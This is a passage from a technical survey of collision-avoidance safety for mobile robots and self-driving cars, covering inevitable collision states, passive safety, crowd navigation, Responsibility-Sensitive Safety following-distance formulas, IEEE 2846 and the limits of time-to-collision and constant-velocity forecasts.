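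A collision can be inevitable even if which object the robot hits depends on the manoeuvre it chooses. A robot might hit a pillar if it swerves and a trolley if it brakes, although it could avoid either one if the other were not there. A monitor that checks objects one at a time would classify this state as safe. The correct calculation finds, for each manoeuvre, the set of all states from which the robot would hit at least one object. The inevitable collision states are those that appear in every manoeuvre's set.

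A robot has infinitely many possible manoeuvres, so software tries only some of them, such as braking or matching the velocity of an approaching object. This simplification is conservative. The software may miss an escape and raise a false alarm, but any escape it finds is real if the forecast is right. A Simplex system defines its recoverable states in the same way, but with a single backup controller. A recoverable state is therefore never an inevitable collision state, but an unrecoverable state may still have an escape that the backup controller would not take.

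*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which can account for obstacles that move in the worst possible way. Because this takes a lot of computation, the dissertation trains approximations offline on solutions for representative environments, and a robot can then use the approximations in real time.

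### Three methods that robots used among people

Fraichard applied the criteria to collision-avoidance methods that were already running on robots in public places.

The Nearness Diagram method guided Rackham, a tour-guide robot in a space museum in Toulouse. The method divides the robot's surroundings into angular sectors, finds the free ones, and chooses a direction. It treats a moving person as a stationary object, so it violates the second criterion.

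The Dynamic Window method guided the museum robots Rhino, Minerva and Robox. It considers the speeds and turning rates the robot can reach in the next moment and allows those from which the robot could stop before hitting anything. This satisfies the first criterion, but the method violates the second because it treats everything around the robot as stationary, like the first check in the table.

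The Velocity Obstacle method guided MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station. For each moving object, the method rules out velocities that would lead the robot into a collision if both kept going in a straight line. It violates the third criterion because in practice it ignores collisions beyond a chosen time horizon. Fraichard counts it as meeting the second criterion, which is generous because it assumes that objects move at constant velocity. Time-to-collision, a common warning measure in cars, often relies on the same constant-velocity assumption.

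Velocity Obstacle needs its time limit because every straight line in a closed room eventually hits a wall, so without a limit the method would rule out all movement. The underlying problem is that the method checks only constant velocities, while a robot near a wall can turn or stop.

Automated forklifts and port container carriers had a similar limitation. They braked when their sensors detected something unexpected on the route, but the braking usually accounted only for the vehicle's dynamics, not for the object's motion. Fraichard noted that collisions happened.

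### A comparison with the same knowledge of the future

If a method fails because its forecast is bad, engineers can give it a better one. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2009), in *Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments*, tested how much this helps. They simulated a disc-shaped robot among 23 moving discs in a closed area of 100 by 100 metres. Each of the 23 discs followed a random looping path at a constant speed between 1 and 10 metres per second.

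The experiment compared ICS-Avoid, which keeps the robot out of inevitable collision states, with versions of Dynamic Window and Velocity Obstacle extended to use forecasts of curved motion. All three received the same correct forecasts of the discs' motion for the next 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Each method had five two-minute runs at each setting, with identical random conditions. The table gives the average number of collisions per run.

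| Method | 1 second known | 3 seconds known | 5 seconds known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Window, extended | 9.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Velocity Obstacle, extended | 8.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Inevitable collision states | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a perfect forecast of the next five seconds, the Dynamic Window robot hit something about every 33 seconds. The extended method looks ahead only as far as the robot's stopping time, so much of the forecast goes unused. The 4.2-metre case in the earlier table has the same problem in a less crowded setting.

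The time horizon doesn't explain the whole difference. All three methods choose from a sample of possible commands, and Dynamic Window and Velocity Obstacle can miss a safe command that isn't in their sample. ICS-Avoid always includes commands from the escape manoeuvres it has already found. *Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Schemes for Dynamic Environments*, a companion paper on the same three methods, gives the extent of the forecasting as the primary reason for the difference and how the methods sample commands as the second. The experiment did not separate the two, as it could have by giving Velocity Obstacle the same kind of sample as ICS-Avoid.

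The advantage of ICS-Avoid is clearest with 3 seconds of information, where Velocity Obstacle had at least two collisions in every run and ICS-Avoid had none. At 5 seconds, three of the five Velocity Obstacle runs were also free of collisions, so five runs are too few to say much about the difference. With only one second of information, even ICS-Avoid had ten collisions, seven of them in a single run. Its safety guarantee requires knowledge of the whole relevant future, which no real robot has.

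### Why museum robots rarely hit anyone

Robots that used these methods had good records in museums, although the methods should have led to collisions. Burgard and colleagues (1999) report that Rhino operated for about 47 hours over six days in a German museum, covered 18.6 kilometres and guided more than 2,000 visitors. It had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. One came from a software error in locating the robot, and the others came from hardware failures, mostly neglected batteries, and from omissions in its map. Thrun, Beetz and colleagues (2000) report in *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva* that Minerva covered more than 44 kilometres in two weeks in a Smithsonian museum, at up to 1.63 metres per second.

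Fraichard conjectured that the robots avoided hitting people only because the people avoided the robots. He suggested that there could have been collisions if the people had been blind.

Many of Rhino's visitors tried to defeat the robot by blocking its way for long periods, pushing it towards a staircase, or lining up to look like a wall. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because a frozen model handles a person standing in front of the robot well. The hard case is someone who walks into the robot's path without looking, and nobody reports how often that happened. Rhino was also easy to avoid because it averaged only 37 centimetres per second while moving.

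More recent observations support the idea that people do much of the work of avoiding collisions with robots. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul walking alongside commercial delivery robots. People consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone and instead played a car horn or a recorded voice asking people to let them pass. At the busier site, many pedestrians were on their phones, few looked down at the knee-high robots, and near-collisions and last-moment dodges were frequent. Cheon and Shin describe these findings as partial because their paper is mainly about the research method. *Walking with Robots* (2026) calls such adjustments "accommodation work" and reports that studies of commercial robots have observed them repeatedly.

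People give way to a robot less often if it also adjusts to them. Vassallo and colleagues, in *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, programmed a robot to follow the rules that people use when their paths cross. Walkers then behaved much as they do with another person, whereas walkers in an earlier study had mostly given way to a robot that didn't react.

A low collision count reflects the behavior of both the robot and the crowd, though this doesn't prove that people were the only reason for the museum robots' good records. If people step aside in 99 out of 100 encounters that would otherwise end in contact, a robot that does nothing to avoid contact will still have only one collision per 100 such encounters. To find out what the robot contributes, observers would have to record who moved out of the way.

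A robot's safety record may also not carry over to a place where those around it behave differently. Suppose two identical robots have driven among people for years without trouble, using models that treat everything around them as stationary. They now drive towards each other, each at 1 metre per second and able to brake at 1 metre per second squared. Each calculates a stopping distance of half a metre and starts to brake when the gap is that small. Together they need a full metre, so they collide, each still moving at 0.7 metres per second.

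### Passive safety

Satisfying all three criteria requires a forecast without a time limit, and people are too unpredictable for that. Fraichard (2015) concluded in *Motion Safety with People* that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, where no collision ever occurs, around people.

A conservative forecast has to include every motion a person could make. If it is based only on a maximum walking speed of 2 metres per second, the person could be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and anywhere within 20 metres after ten. This area keeps growing until it fills the whole environment. The monitor then can't rule out a collision wherever the robot is, even if it stands still, so it classifies every state as an inevitable collision state. A probabilistic forecast avoids this problem, but it can only reduce the risk of a collision and can't strictly guarantee safety.

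Fraichard responded, "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Under passive safety, the only guarantee is that if a collision occurs, the robot will be at rest. *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) formalises this guarantee by defining a braking inevitable collision state as one from which the robot can't stop before a collision, whichever braking manoeuvre it chooses. The monitor only has to look ahead until the longest braking manoeuvre ends, so the circles don't have time to fill the room.

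For an object that approaches at speed w, passive safety requires a gap of

v²/(2a) + wv/a

The first term is the robot's stopping distance, and the second is how far the object travels while the robot stops. In the earlier example this comes to 4 metres, so the 4.2-metre case is passively safe, meaning the object still reaches the robot but only after the robot has stopped.

The method also covers people the robot can't see. Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on the edge of the robot's field of view as a possible moving object. Anyone hidden behind a corner must cross that edge before reaching the robot, so the monitor doesn't need to model what is beyond it. In a simulated demonstration with a car-like robot and nine braking manoeuvres, the main geometric operations took a few milliseconds. The guarantee assumes that the sensors detect everything within view and that nothing exceeds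 the stated top speed, so a cyclist can invalidate the guarantee if engineers set that speed for walkers.

Passive safety would prevent all collisions if everything that moved obeyed it, and Fraichard thinks it reasonable to assume that people also try to avoid collisions. But safety then depends on other people again, and a stationary robot can still hurt someone. A robot that stops directly in front of a cyclist, for example, satisfies passive safety. Bouraine and colleagues mention a stronger version, passive friendly safety, which also leaves the other party time to stop or get out of the way. If the object in the example started braking only once the robot had stopped, and then needed a metre to stop, the gap would have to be 5 metres.

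The other drawback is lower speed. If a robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and people might walk towards it at 2 metres per second, it can travel at almost 1.5 metres per second with 4 metres of clear space. It has to stay below 0.45 metres per second with 1 metre of space, and below 0.24 with half a metre.

### Predicting every permitted motion

Set-based prediction computes all the places another road user could occupy at each moment, given limits on its motion. Assuming that other vehicles follow traffic rules can narrow down these places. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff assume that other vehicles don't exceed a known acceleration, stop accelerating at a set speed, don't drive backwards, keep safe distances, change only into lanes with the same direction of travel, and don't accelerate while another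 vehicle overtakes them.

Pek and Althoff also avoid an endless forecast by checking the state in which a plan ends. A state is invariably safe if the car can get from it to another safe state without a collision, and so on forever. They end this sequence with the car stopped in its lane behind another stopped vehicle. The software can then check a few seconds of driving in detail and confirm that the last state is invariably safe. Black-Box Simplex similarly requires every stored plan to end in something the machine can do forever.

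In one simulated example, a car overtakes another on a city street. Two plans, each 3.5 seconds long, are both free of collisions. The first ends 37.2 metres along the road at 10.3 metres per second. The second ends only slightly farther along and faster, at 39.9 metres and 11.1 metres per second, but only the first leaves enough room to stop behind the next vehicle. A check that stopped at 3.5 seconds would have passed both plans. Computing the safe set and checking the plan against it took less than 0.3 milliseconds.

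That speed comes partly from a conservative shortcut. Pek and Althoff use formulas for following and swerving distances to compute a somewhat smaller set than the true one. In this example, the boundary of their set was at most 3.1 metres from the boundary given by a much slower calculation that overestimates the true set, so the shortcut leaves out little space.

Assuming that other drivers obey the traffic rules is a bigger concession, because the forecast is conservative only for those who do, and drivers do cut in and speed. Pek and Althoff note that the self-driving car would not be accountable for a collision caused by another driver breaking the rules. That may settle who is to blame, but the passengers are still in a crash. Engineers can drop an assumption they don't trust, but doing so enlarges the predicted areas and shrinks the safe set. If they drop too many, the forecast goes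 back to the growing circles.

### Robots that cannot move in crowds

Pedestrians follow few rules that a monitor could use, and they walk close together. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls the result the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

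In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues measured this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot had to cross 6 metres of floor among customers whose movements were unscripted. Over about three months, the researchers completed 488 runs with several kinds of planning software and with human operators.

The most cautious program was based on Dynamic Window. It drove only straight ahead, at up to 0.3 metres per second, and forecast people's motion half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop from full speed. The researchers tuned it to be as bold as possible while remaining safe. It never had an unsafe run, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped advancing and waited for the crowd to thin, whereas human operators got the robot through denser crowds.

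A second program could move in any direction and used a more sophisticated forecast of each person's path, but it did not model how people react to the robot, and it was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs. A third program used similar forecasts but assumed that people and the robot would make room for each other, and it was unsafe in 19 percent of 108 runs. A version that kept this assumption but did not forecast where people were heading was unsafe in 28 percent of runs. All the programs that kept moving failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder.

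A run could count as unsafe without a collision, because the operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. Many of the second program's failures happened because it found no path through the crowd and crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise. The operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced the crowd. Even so, the difference between 63 and 19 percent is large and suggests that the missing reaction was the main problem.

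Trautman argues that better forecasts of individual people would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. There may be no gap wide enough for the robot, even if the software predicts exactly where everyone would walk if the robot weren't there. People get through because others shift slightly to let them pass. A model that leaves out this response will find no path, however accurately it predicts each person's movement.

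Including people's response to the robot in the forecast gets the robot moving, but the forecast is then nominal, so it can miss a danger when somebody doesn't step aside. Expecting people to make room turns Fraichard's conjecture about the museum robots into a design principle. The trade seems sensible for a slow robot in a cafeteria, where a mistake means a bump, but much worse for a heavy vehicle.

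Some newer methods try to make the robot rely less often on people giving way. *HiCrowd* (2026) steers the robot to follow a group already walking in a suitable direction, while a separate short-range controller avoids collisions. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues, 2026) predicts where people will walk and orders the robot's stops to avoid congestion. Many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, so it is hard to tell how far such methods extend the cafeteria results. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the methods would still work in crowds denser than those their developers used.

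## Distance and braking formulas and the physics they omit

Forecasting is easier for a car following another car than for a robot in a crowd. Both cars move along the same lane, and the one in front can only slow down so fast, so a short formula can give the gap that the car behind needs. Two widely used formulas are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which gives a minimum distance and comes with a proof, and time-to-collision, which gives a number of seconds and has no proof.

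### The RSS following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which came out of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS aims for a self-driving car that never causes an accident. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop the others from driving into it. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page lists five rules: the car must keep its distance from the car in front, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

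The first rule has a formula for the worst case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind needs a moment to respond, might be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes too. It needs a gap of at least

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r, the speed of the rear car
- v_f, the speed of the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
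- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time
- b_r, the least the rear car will brake after that
- b_f, the most the front car might brake

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which is subtracted because it reduces the gap the rear car needs.

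Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and 36.75 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres. The gap therefore has to be at least 22 metres.

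On a slippery road that halves both braking figures, both stopping distances double and the gap has to be about 34 metres. If the monitor still uses the dry-road figures and allows 22 metres, the rear car can hit the front car with a speed difference of about 7 metres per second. This is the same error as in the car with weak brakes, but caused by the road surface.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to brake at b_r or harder once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. The rear car can apply the rule to each nearby car separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in KeYmaera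 X, a theorem prover, and proved that it allows no collisions in the direction of travel. The machine-checked proof leaves little room for mistakes in the algebra, but it doesn't check whether the braking figures supplied to the model are correct.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know how well the front car brakes, and that a very high value for b_f makes the formula safer but less useful. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap in the example would have to be 47 metres. They argue that regulators should set the values, and mention that these could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

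### What the braking figures depend on

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what someone would have to know to supply those figures. The paper came out of a joint project to check and improve RSS, with support from Intel.

The grip between tyres and road limits how hard a car can brake. That grip is the friction coefficient multiplied by the force pressing the car onto the road. The coefficient depends on the tyres as well as the surface, and it can exceed 1, so nobody can prove an upper limit on the front car's braking without also restricting which tyres people may fit.

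A car needs more distance to stop downhill because gravity pulls it forward and because it presses less firmly on a sloping road, which reduces friction. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, which is typical of ice, a car braking on a downhill gradient of one in ten does not slow down.

Curves matter because steering uses the same grip as braking. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, describe this as a shared friction budget:

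√(braking² + cornering²) ≤ μg

where μ is the friction coefficient, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cornering is the car's sideways acceleration. A car taking a bend of 60 metres radius at 10 metres per second needs about 1.7 metres per second squared for cornering. On dry asphalt with a coefficient of 0.8, that reduces the available braking by about 2 percent. On snow with a coefficient of 0.2, it takes away nearly half.

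Braking also depends on each car's condition and equipment. Koopman and colleagues list overheated brakes, brakes wet from a puddle, cold tyres, worn tread and damaged brake actuators as reasons why the rear car might stop more slowly than expected. The front car might stop faster than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. Most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), but they think some on public roads probably can.

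Any of these can also change while the cars are braking. The front car might brake on a strip of road that other tyres have cleared of snow, while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice. In the earlier example, if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car manages only 3 m/s², the gap has to be 59 metres, far more than when the road is slippery for both. The front car might also hit a boulder that has just fallen onto the road and stop faster than any brakes allow.

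Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second under different assumptions about braking, with a response time of half a second. The table gives some of their results in metres, using the worst case in each range.

| Front car's braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car brakes at 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car brakes at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
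| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| 1 g or more | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

Across the full table, the gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres. The bottom row sets no upper limit on the front car's braking, so its values assume that the front car stops instantly. A monitor that used 727 metres everywhere would be conservative, but people would not want to ride in the car, and other drivers would move into the gap.

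Even that distance isn't always enough. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley in which the front car slides down one side and partway up the other, then slides back into the car behind, which can't stop either. They admit that this sounds extreme, but point out that cars and even trucks do sometimes slide backwards down icy hills.

Simulation may not reveal such combinations. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *Simulating the Unseen* that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. Low friction, late braking and poor visibility therefore rarely occur together at a realistic rate, and a test report that counts only simulated kilometres wouldn't show this.

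### Cars that collide before they stop

The original formula also has a mathematical gap. Its proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. In that case the distance between them is smallest either at the start or after both have stopped, so comparing stopping points is enough. Koopman and colleagues noticed that this fails when the rear car can brake harder. The cars can then collide midway through the manoeuvre, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

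For example, a car doing 24 metres per second comes up behind a loaded lorry doing 20, and the lorry brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car can brake at 8, and its response time and acceleration are the same as before. The original formula requires a gap of only 1.3 metres. With a gap of 5 metres, the car is calculated to stop 3.7 metres behind the lorry. But it hits the lorry 0.9 seconds after the lorry starts to brake, with a speed difference of 5.6 metres per second.

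The corrected formula adds a second calculation for cases where the rear car brakes harder and is still faster at the end of its response time. This calculation gives the gap needed to avoid contact when the two speeds are equal, which is when the cars are closest. The monitor uses the larger of the two distances, here 8.9 metres. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, also takes the larger of two bounds for braking distances between cars going the same way.

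This error is easy to fix because the missing case was already within the model. It needed no new measurement, unlike the friction coefficient.

### Separate proofs for narrow conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many narrow sets, which they call micro-operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry roads, and another icy hills. Each has strict limits on friction, slope and braking, so engineers can prove that a following distance is safe in the worst case within those limits. The car then switches between sets as conditions change. The delivery robot in the earlier section similarly used a different recoverable set for each range of path curvature.

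The car must still determine which set applies. If it selects the dry-road set on ice, the proof is still valid but does not apply. Koopman and colleagues accept this but argue that the proposal is still an improvement because it confines all the uncertainty to the choice of set. They suggest using prior expectations to help make that choice. For example, the car would treat near-freezing weather as a sign of ice on a bridge before detecting any, and a ball rolling into the street as a sign that a child may follow. They left the mathematics of switching between sets to future work.

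Expectations about grip are necessary because poor grip, like the weak brakes described earlier, stays hidden during gentle driving. Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that the available friction can generally be observed only at the limits of tyre grip. Some methods use small differences in tyre slip well below those limits, but the signal is noisy and doesn't always match the friction. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car might test its brakes occasionally, though they say the practicalities need much more work.

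Ojala's own method searches data after the drive for moments when a tyre slipped enough to reveal the limit of its grip, then uses them to estimate friction along the rest of the route. Cars could share the resulting maps to warn drivers of icy bends ahead. Such a warning depends on an earlier car having reached that limit nearby after the ice formed. Ojala validated the method in simulation.

Yang and colleagues instead use camera images of the road ahead. Every two seconds, a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and answers in text) classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy. The system then sets the limits for an RSS-based controller using a friction coefficient of 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads or 0.2 for snowy roads. In simulations where the car in front suddenly braked to a stop, the researchers compared this system with the same controller using a fixed coefficient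 of 0.8.

On a dry road, both versions succeeded in all 18 runs. On snow, the adaptive version succeeded in all 18, while the fixed version failed in half. The fixed version usually failed because it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and slid out of its lane. It rarely stopped too close to the car in front, because its following distance happened to be large enough. A check on following distance alone would have missed most of its failures.

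The experiment shows the value of knowing the friction, but it made friction unusually easy to determine. The vision model identified the surface correctly in more than 99 percent of test images, after training on images from the same simulator. Snow always looked like snow and always had the same friction. The labels did not include ice, and black ice on a real road can look merely wet.

### RSS and IEEE 2846 in 2026

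Mobileye still presents RSS as the basis of its cars' driving decisions, and it lists a 2019 Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define minimum safe distances. Researchers continue to extend the model. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving software that runs on computers outside the car.

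The engineering organisation IEEE published the related international standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. Developers can use RSS or another approach. IEEE excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system, so a car could meet it and still misjudge its tyres' grip on ice.

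The standard is still active. In a May status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and kinds of road user. The approved draft was on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 and includes methods for choosing the values of the assumptions. Leaving that choice to developers gives them more discretion than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind when they asked for regulation. The working group has eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye.

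### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision is how long two cars would take to touch if both kept their present speeds:

gap/(v_r − v_f)

According to *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026), most safety benchmarks for autonomous driving use time-to-collision, and collision-avoidance systems in aircraft use a related measure.

The time-to-collision formula gives a meaningful answer only when the rear car is faster. If the speeds are equal, the formula divides by zero, and if the rear car is slower, the gap is growing and the result is negative. The usual convention, which *PAVE* (2025) follows in a dataset of production automated vehicles, is to set time-to-collision to infinity in both cases. This is correct if both cars keep a constant velocity, since they would never meet. But the main danger in following closely is that the car ahead might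 brake, which the constant-velocity assumption rules out.

Suppose two cars are travelling 13 metres apart, both at 12 metres per second. The front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it stops. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard. The table compares a rear driver who holds a steady speed during that second with one who keeps accelerating at 1 metre per second squared.

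| | Steady speed | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision just before the front car brakes | Infinite | Infinite |
| Distance covered while reacting | 12 m | 12.5 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 12 m | 14.1 m |
| Room available (the gap plus the front car's 12 m) | 25 m | 25 m |
| Result | Stops 1 m short | Hits the front car at 4.4 m/s |

Both drivers are perfectly safe by the time-to-collision measure. RSS with the same figures would require both to keep a distance of 14.6 metres, because it always allows for acceleration during the response time. It would warn of the collision, but it would also raise a false alarm for the steady driver if that driver never speeds up.

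Once the front car brakes, time-to-collision becomes finite and falls quickly, but the alarm may still come too late. With a common threshold of 1.5 seconds, the alarm for the accelerating driver sounds 0.94 seconds after the front car starts to brake. The rear car must be braking by 0.90 seconds to avoid the collision, so even an automatic brake that responded instantly would be too late. A threshold of 4 seconds would trigger the alarm after 0.44 seconds, early enough for an automatic brake but too late for a driver who needs a second to react.

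Raising the threshold also causes more false alarms, and experts don't agree on where to set it. Li, Cao and colleagues report no consensus on how dangerous values between 1 and 2.5 seconds are, and they note that many situations below 1.5 seconds end without a crash.

### Modelled collisions in ordinary traffic

Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, measured how often time-to-collision gives no score in ordinary driving. Aerial recordings of an expressway in Nanjing, taken at 24 frames per second, contained 745,540 frames in which one vehicle was following another. In 51.2 percent of those frames, the follower was no faster than the vehicle in front, so time-to-collision was infinite.

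For every frame, Laughter calculated what would have happened if the vehicle in front had braked at that moment. The calculation is the same as in the table above, including the reaction time and braking figures, but the speeds, gap and acceleration come from the recording. If the follower was slowing down, its acceleration counted as zero. In 7.6 percent of the unscored frames, about 29,000 in all, the follower would have hit the vehicle in front.

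These are modelled collisions. The data contain no crashes, and the vehicles in front did not suddenly brake to a stop at those moments. The frames are also far from independent, because they come from about a thousand vehicles, each followed for around half a minute.

Across all the frames, 14.7 percent led to a modelled collision, compared with roughly 22 percent of those where the follower was faster. The unscored half, where every frame counts as infinitely safe under time-to-collision, was therefore less dangerous on average, but it still produced about a quarter of all the modelled collisions.

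The totals depend heavily on the assumed braking and reaction times. Laughter repeated the calculation with 27 combinations of values. Time-to-collision rates a frame as safe when it is infinite or above the threshold. Among these frames, the share with a modelled collision ranged from 0.3 to 66.4 percent, with a median of about 15, so some danger goes unscored under every combination.

Laughter emphasises the follower's acceleration, but that acceleration explains only a minority of the modelled collisions. In the three merging lanes where these were most common, 19 to 23 percent of frames led to a collision, but only 3 to 5 percent did so because the follower was accelerating. In the other collisions, the follower was too close. Time headway, a much simpler measure (roughly, the gap divided by the follower's speed), would detect many of these cases. *SEIDM* (2026), a model for controlling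 self-driving cars, combines headway with time-to-collision because, when both cars are travelling fast at similar speeds, time-to-collision stays large even as the gap shrinks.

A simulation with followers that react gave some evidence that acceleration matters. With gaps of 12 to 20 metres and the front car braking at 6 metres per second squared, the collision rate rose from 22 to 60 percent as the follower's acceleration increased. Laughter's own formula underestimated collisions in the simulation because it assumed harder braking than the simulated drivers applied. It predicted contact in 16.5 percent of the 4,200 simulated braking events, but contact occurred in 30.2 percent.

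### Tests on recorded crashes

Real crashes give a better test of a warning measure. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures on recordings from a year-long study of 100 instrumented cars, using 180 sequences that led to a crash or near-crash and 129 that were safe. The measures included a version of time-to-collision that also covers sideways movement and a score that the researchers trained on such recordings.

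When the alarm threshold was set to catch at least 80 percent of the dangerous sequences, more than 99 percent of the alarms were correct for both the learned score and time-to-collision. When it was set to catch at least 90 percent, 99 percent of the learned score's alarms were still correct, but only 65 percent of time-to-collision's were. Sounding the alarm in every sequence would be barely worse, at 58 percent. Time-to-collision therefore works well for most dangerous situations but can hardly distinguish the rest from safe driving.

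Like the learned score, two simple formulas do better, and they need no training. At the same setting, a measure of the braking or swerving needed to avoid contact was right 97 percent of the time, and a measure of how narrowly two vehicles miss each other at a shared point was right 98 percent of the time. The comparison probably overstates how well all the measures perform, because the researchers excluded any safe sequence with braking above 1.5 metres per second squared, and ordinary hard braking is a likely source of false alarms.

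## Experiments on forecasting people and traffic

In 2019, researchers found that the constant-velocity assumption used in time-to-collision predicted pedestrians' paths more accurately, on average, than leading neural networks, even though pedestrians can stop or turn within a single step. This is the strongest evidence for simple models in forecasting, and it matters for safety monitors because a constant-velocity forecast takes almost no time to compute. Later experiments, mostly on cars, found only a weak link between more accurate forecasts and better driving.

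### Constant velocity against neural networks

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared a constant-velocity model with eight other methods, using video recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, including university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each method received a pedestrian's positions over 3.2 seconds and predicted the next 4.8 seconds in steps of 0.4 seconds. The researchers tested each learning method on one scene after training it on the other four. The constant-velocity model needed no training and used only the last two positions.

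The table gives the distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over the five scenes, for the methods that make a single prediction. The first column of figures averages over all steps, and the second covers only the last step.

| Method | Average error | Error after 4.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED, a leading neural network | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
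| SR-LSTM, a leading network that also models neighbours | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.74 m | 1.48 m |
| Constant acceleration | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |
| Basic recurrent network | 0.99 m | 2.08 m |

A constant-acceleration model uses one more past position than a constant-velocity model but predicts far less accurately. If a pedestrian slows from 1.4 to 1.2 metres per second between two time steps, the model extrapolates that deceleration and predicts that the pedestrian will stop 2.4 seconds later and then walk backwards.

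The straight line beat RED, the best network, by only 5 centimetres, and nearly all of that came from one scene, Hotel, where its error was 0.27 metres and RED's was 0.47. Over the other four scenes, the straight line's error averaged 0.42 metres and RED's averaged 0.43, so the two were about equal there.

The remaining two methods were generative networks, which produce many possible paths for each person. Researchers usually score them by drawing 20 paths and counting only the one closest to the path the person took. To get a comparable score, Schöller and colleagues drew 20 straight lines for each person, randomly varying the direction. The best of the 20 had an average error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 and 0.54 for the two networks, although the better network had the lower error in three of the five scenes. This score is of limited use for judging a monitor, because nobody can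 tell in advance which of the 20 paths will be closest.

### Why the straight line did well

To find out why the networks did no better, Schöller and colleagues changed the information that RED and the small feed-forward network could learn from.

The networks had partly learned the layout of their training scenes. In most of the videos people walk across the picture, but at Hotel they mostly walk up and down it, and the networks applied the pattern from the other scenes. The researchers then gave the feed-forward network each person's movements instead of their positions, and rotated the training paths at random. Its error at Hotel fell from 1.59 to 0.30 metres, and its average over all five scenes fell from 0.74 to 0.42 metres. RED reached 0.41 metres with the same changes. Much of the networks' disadvantage therefore came from a fixable training problem.

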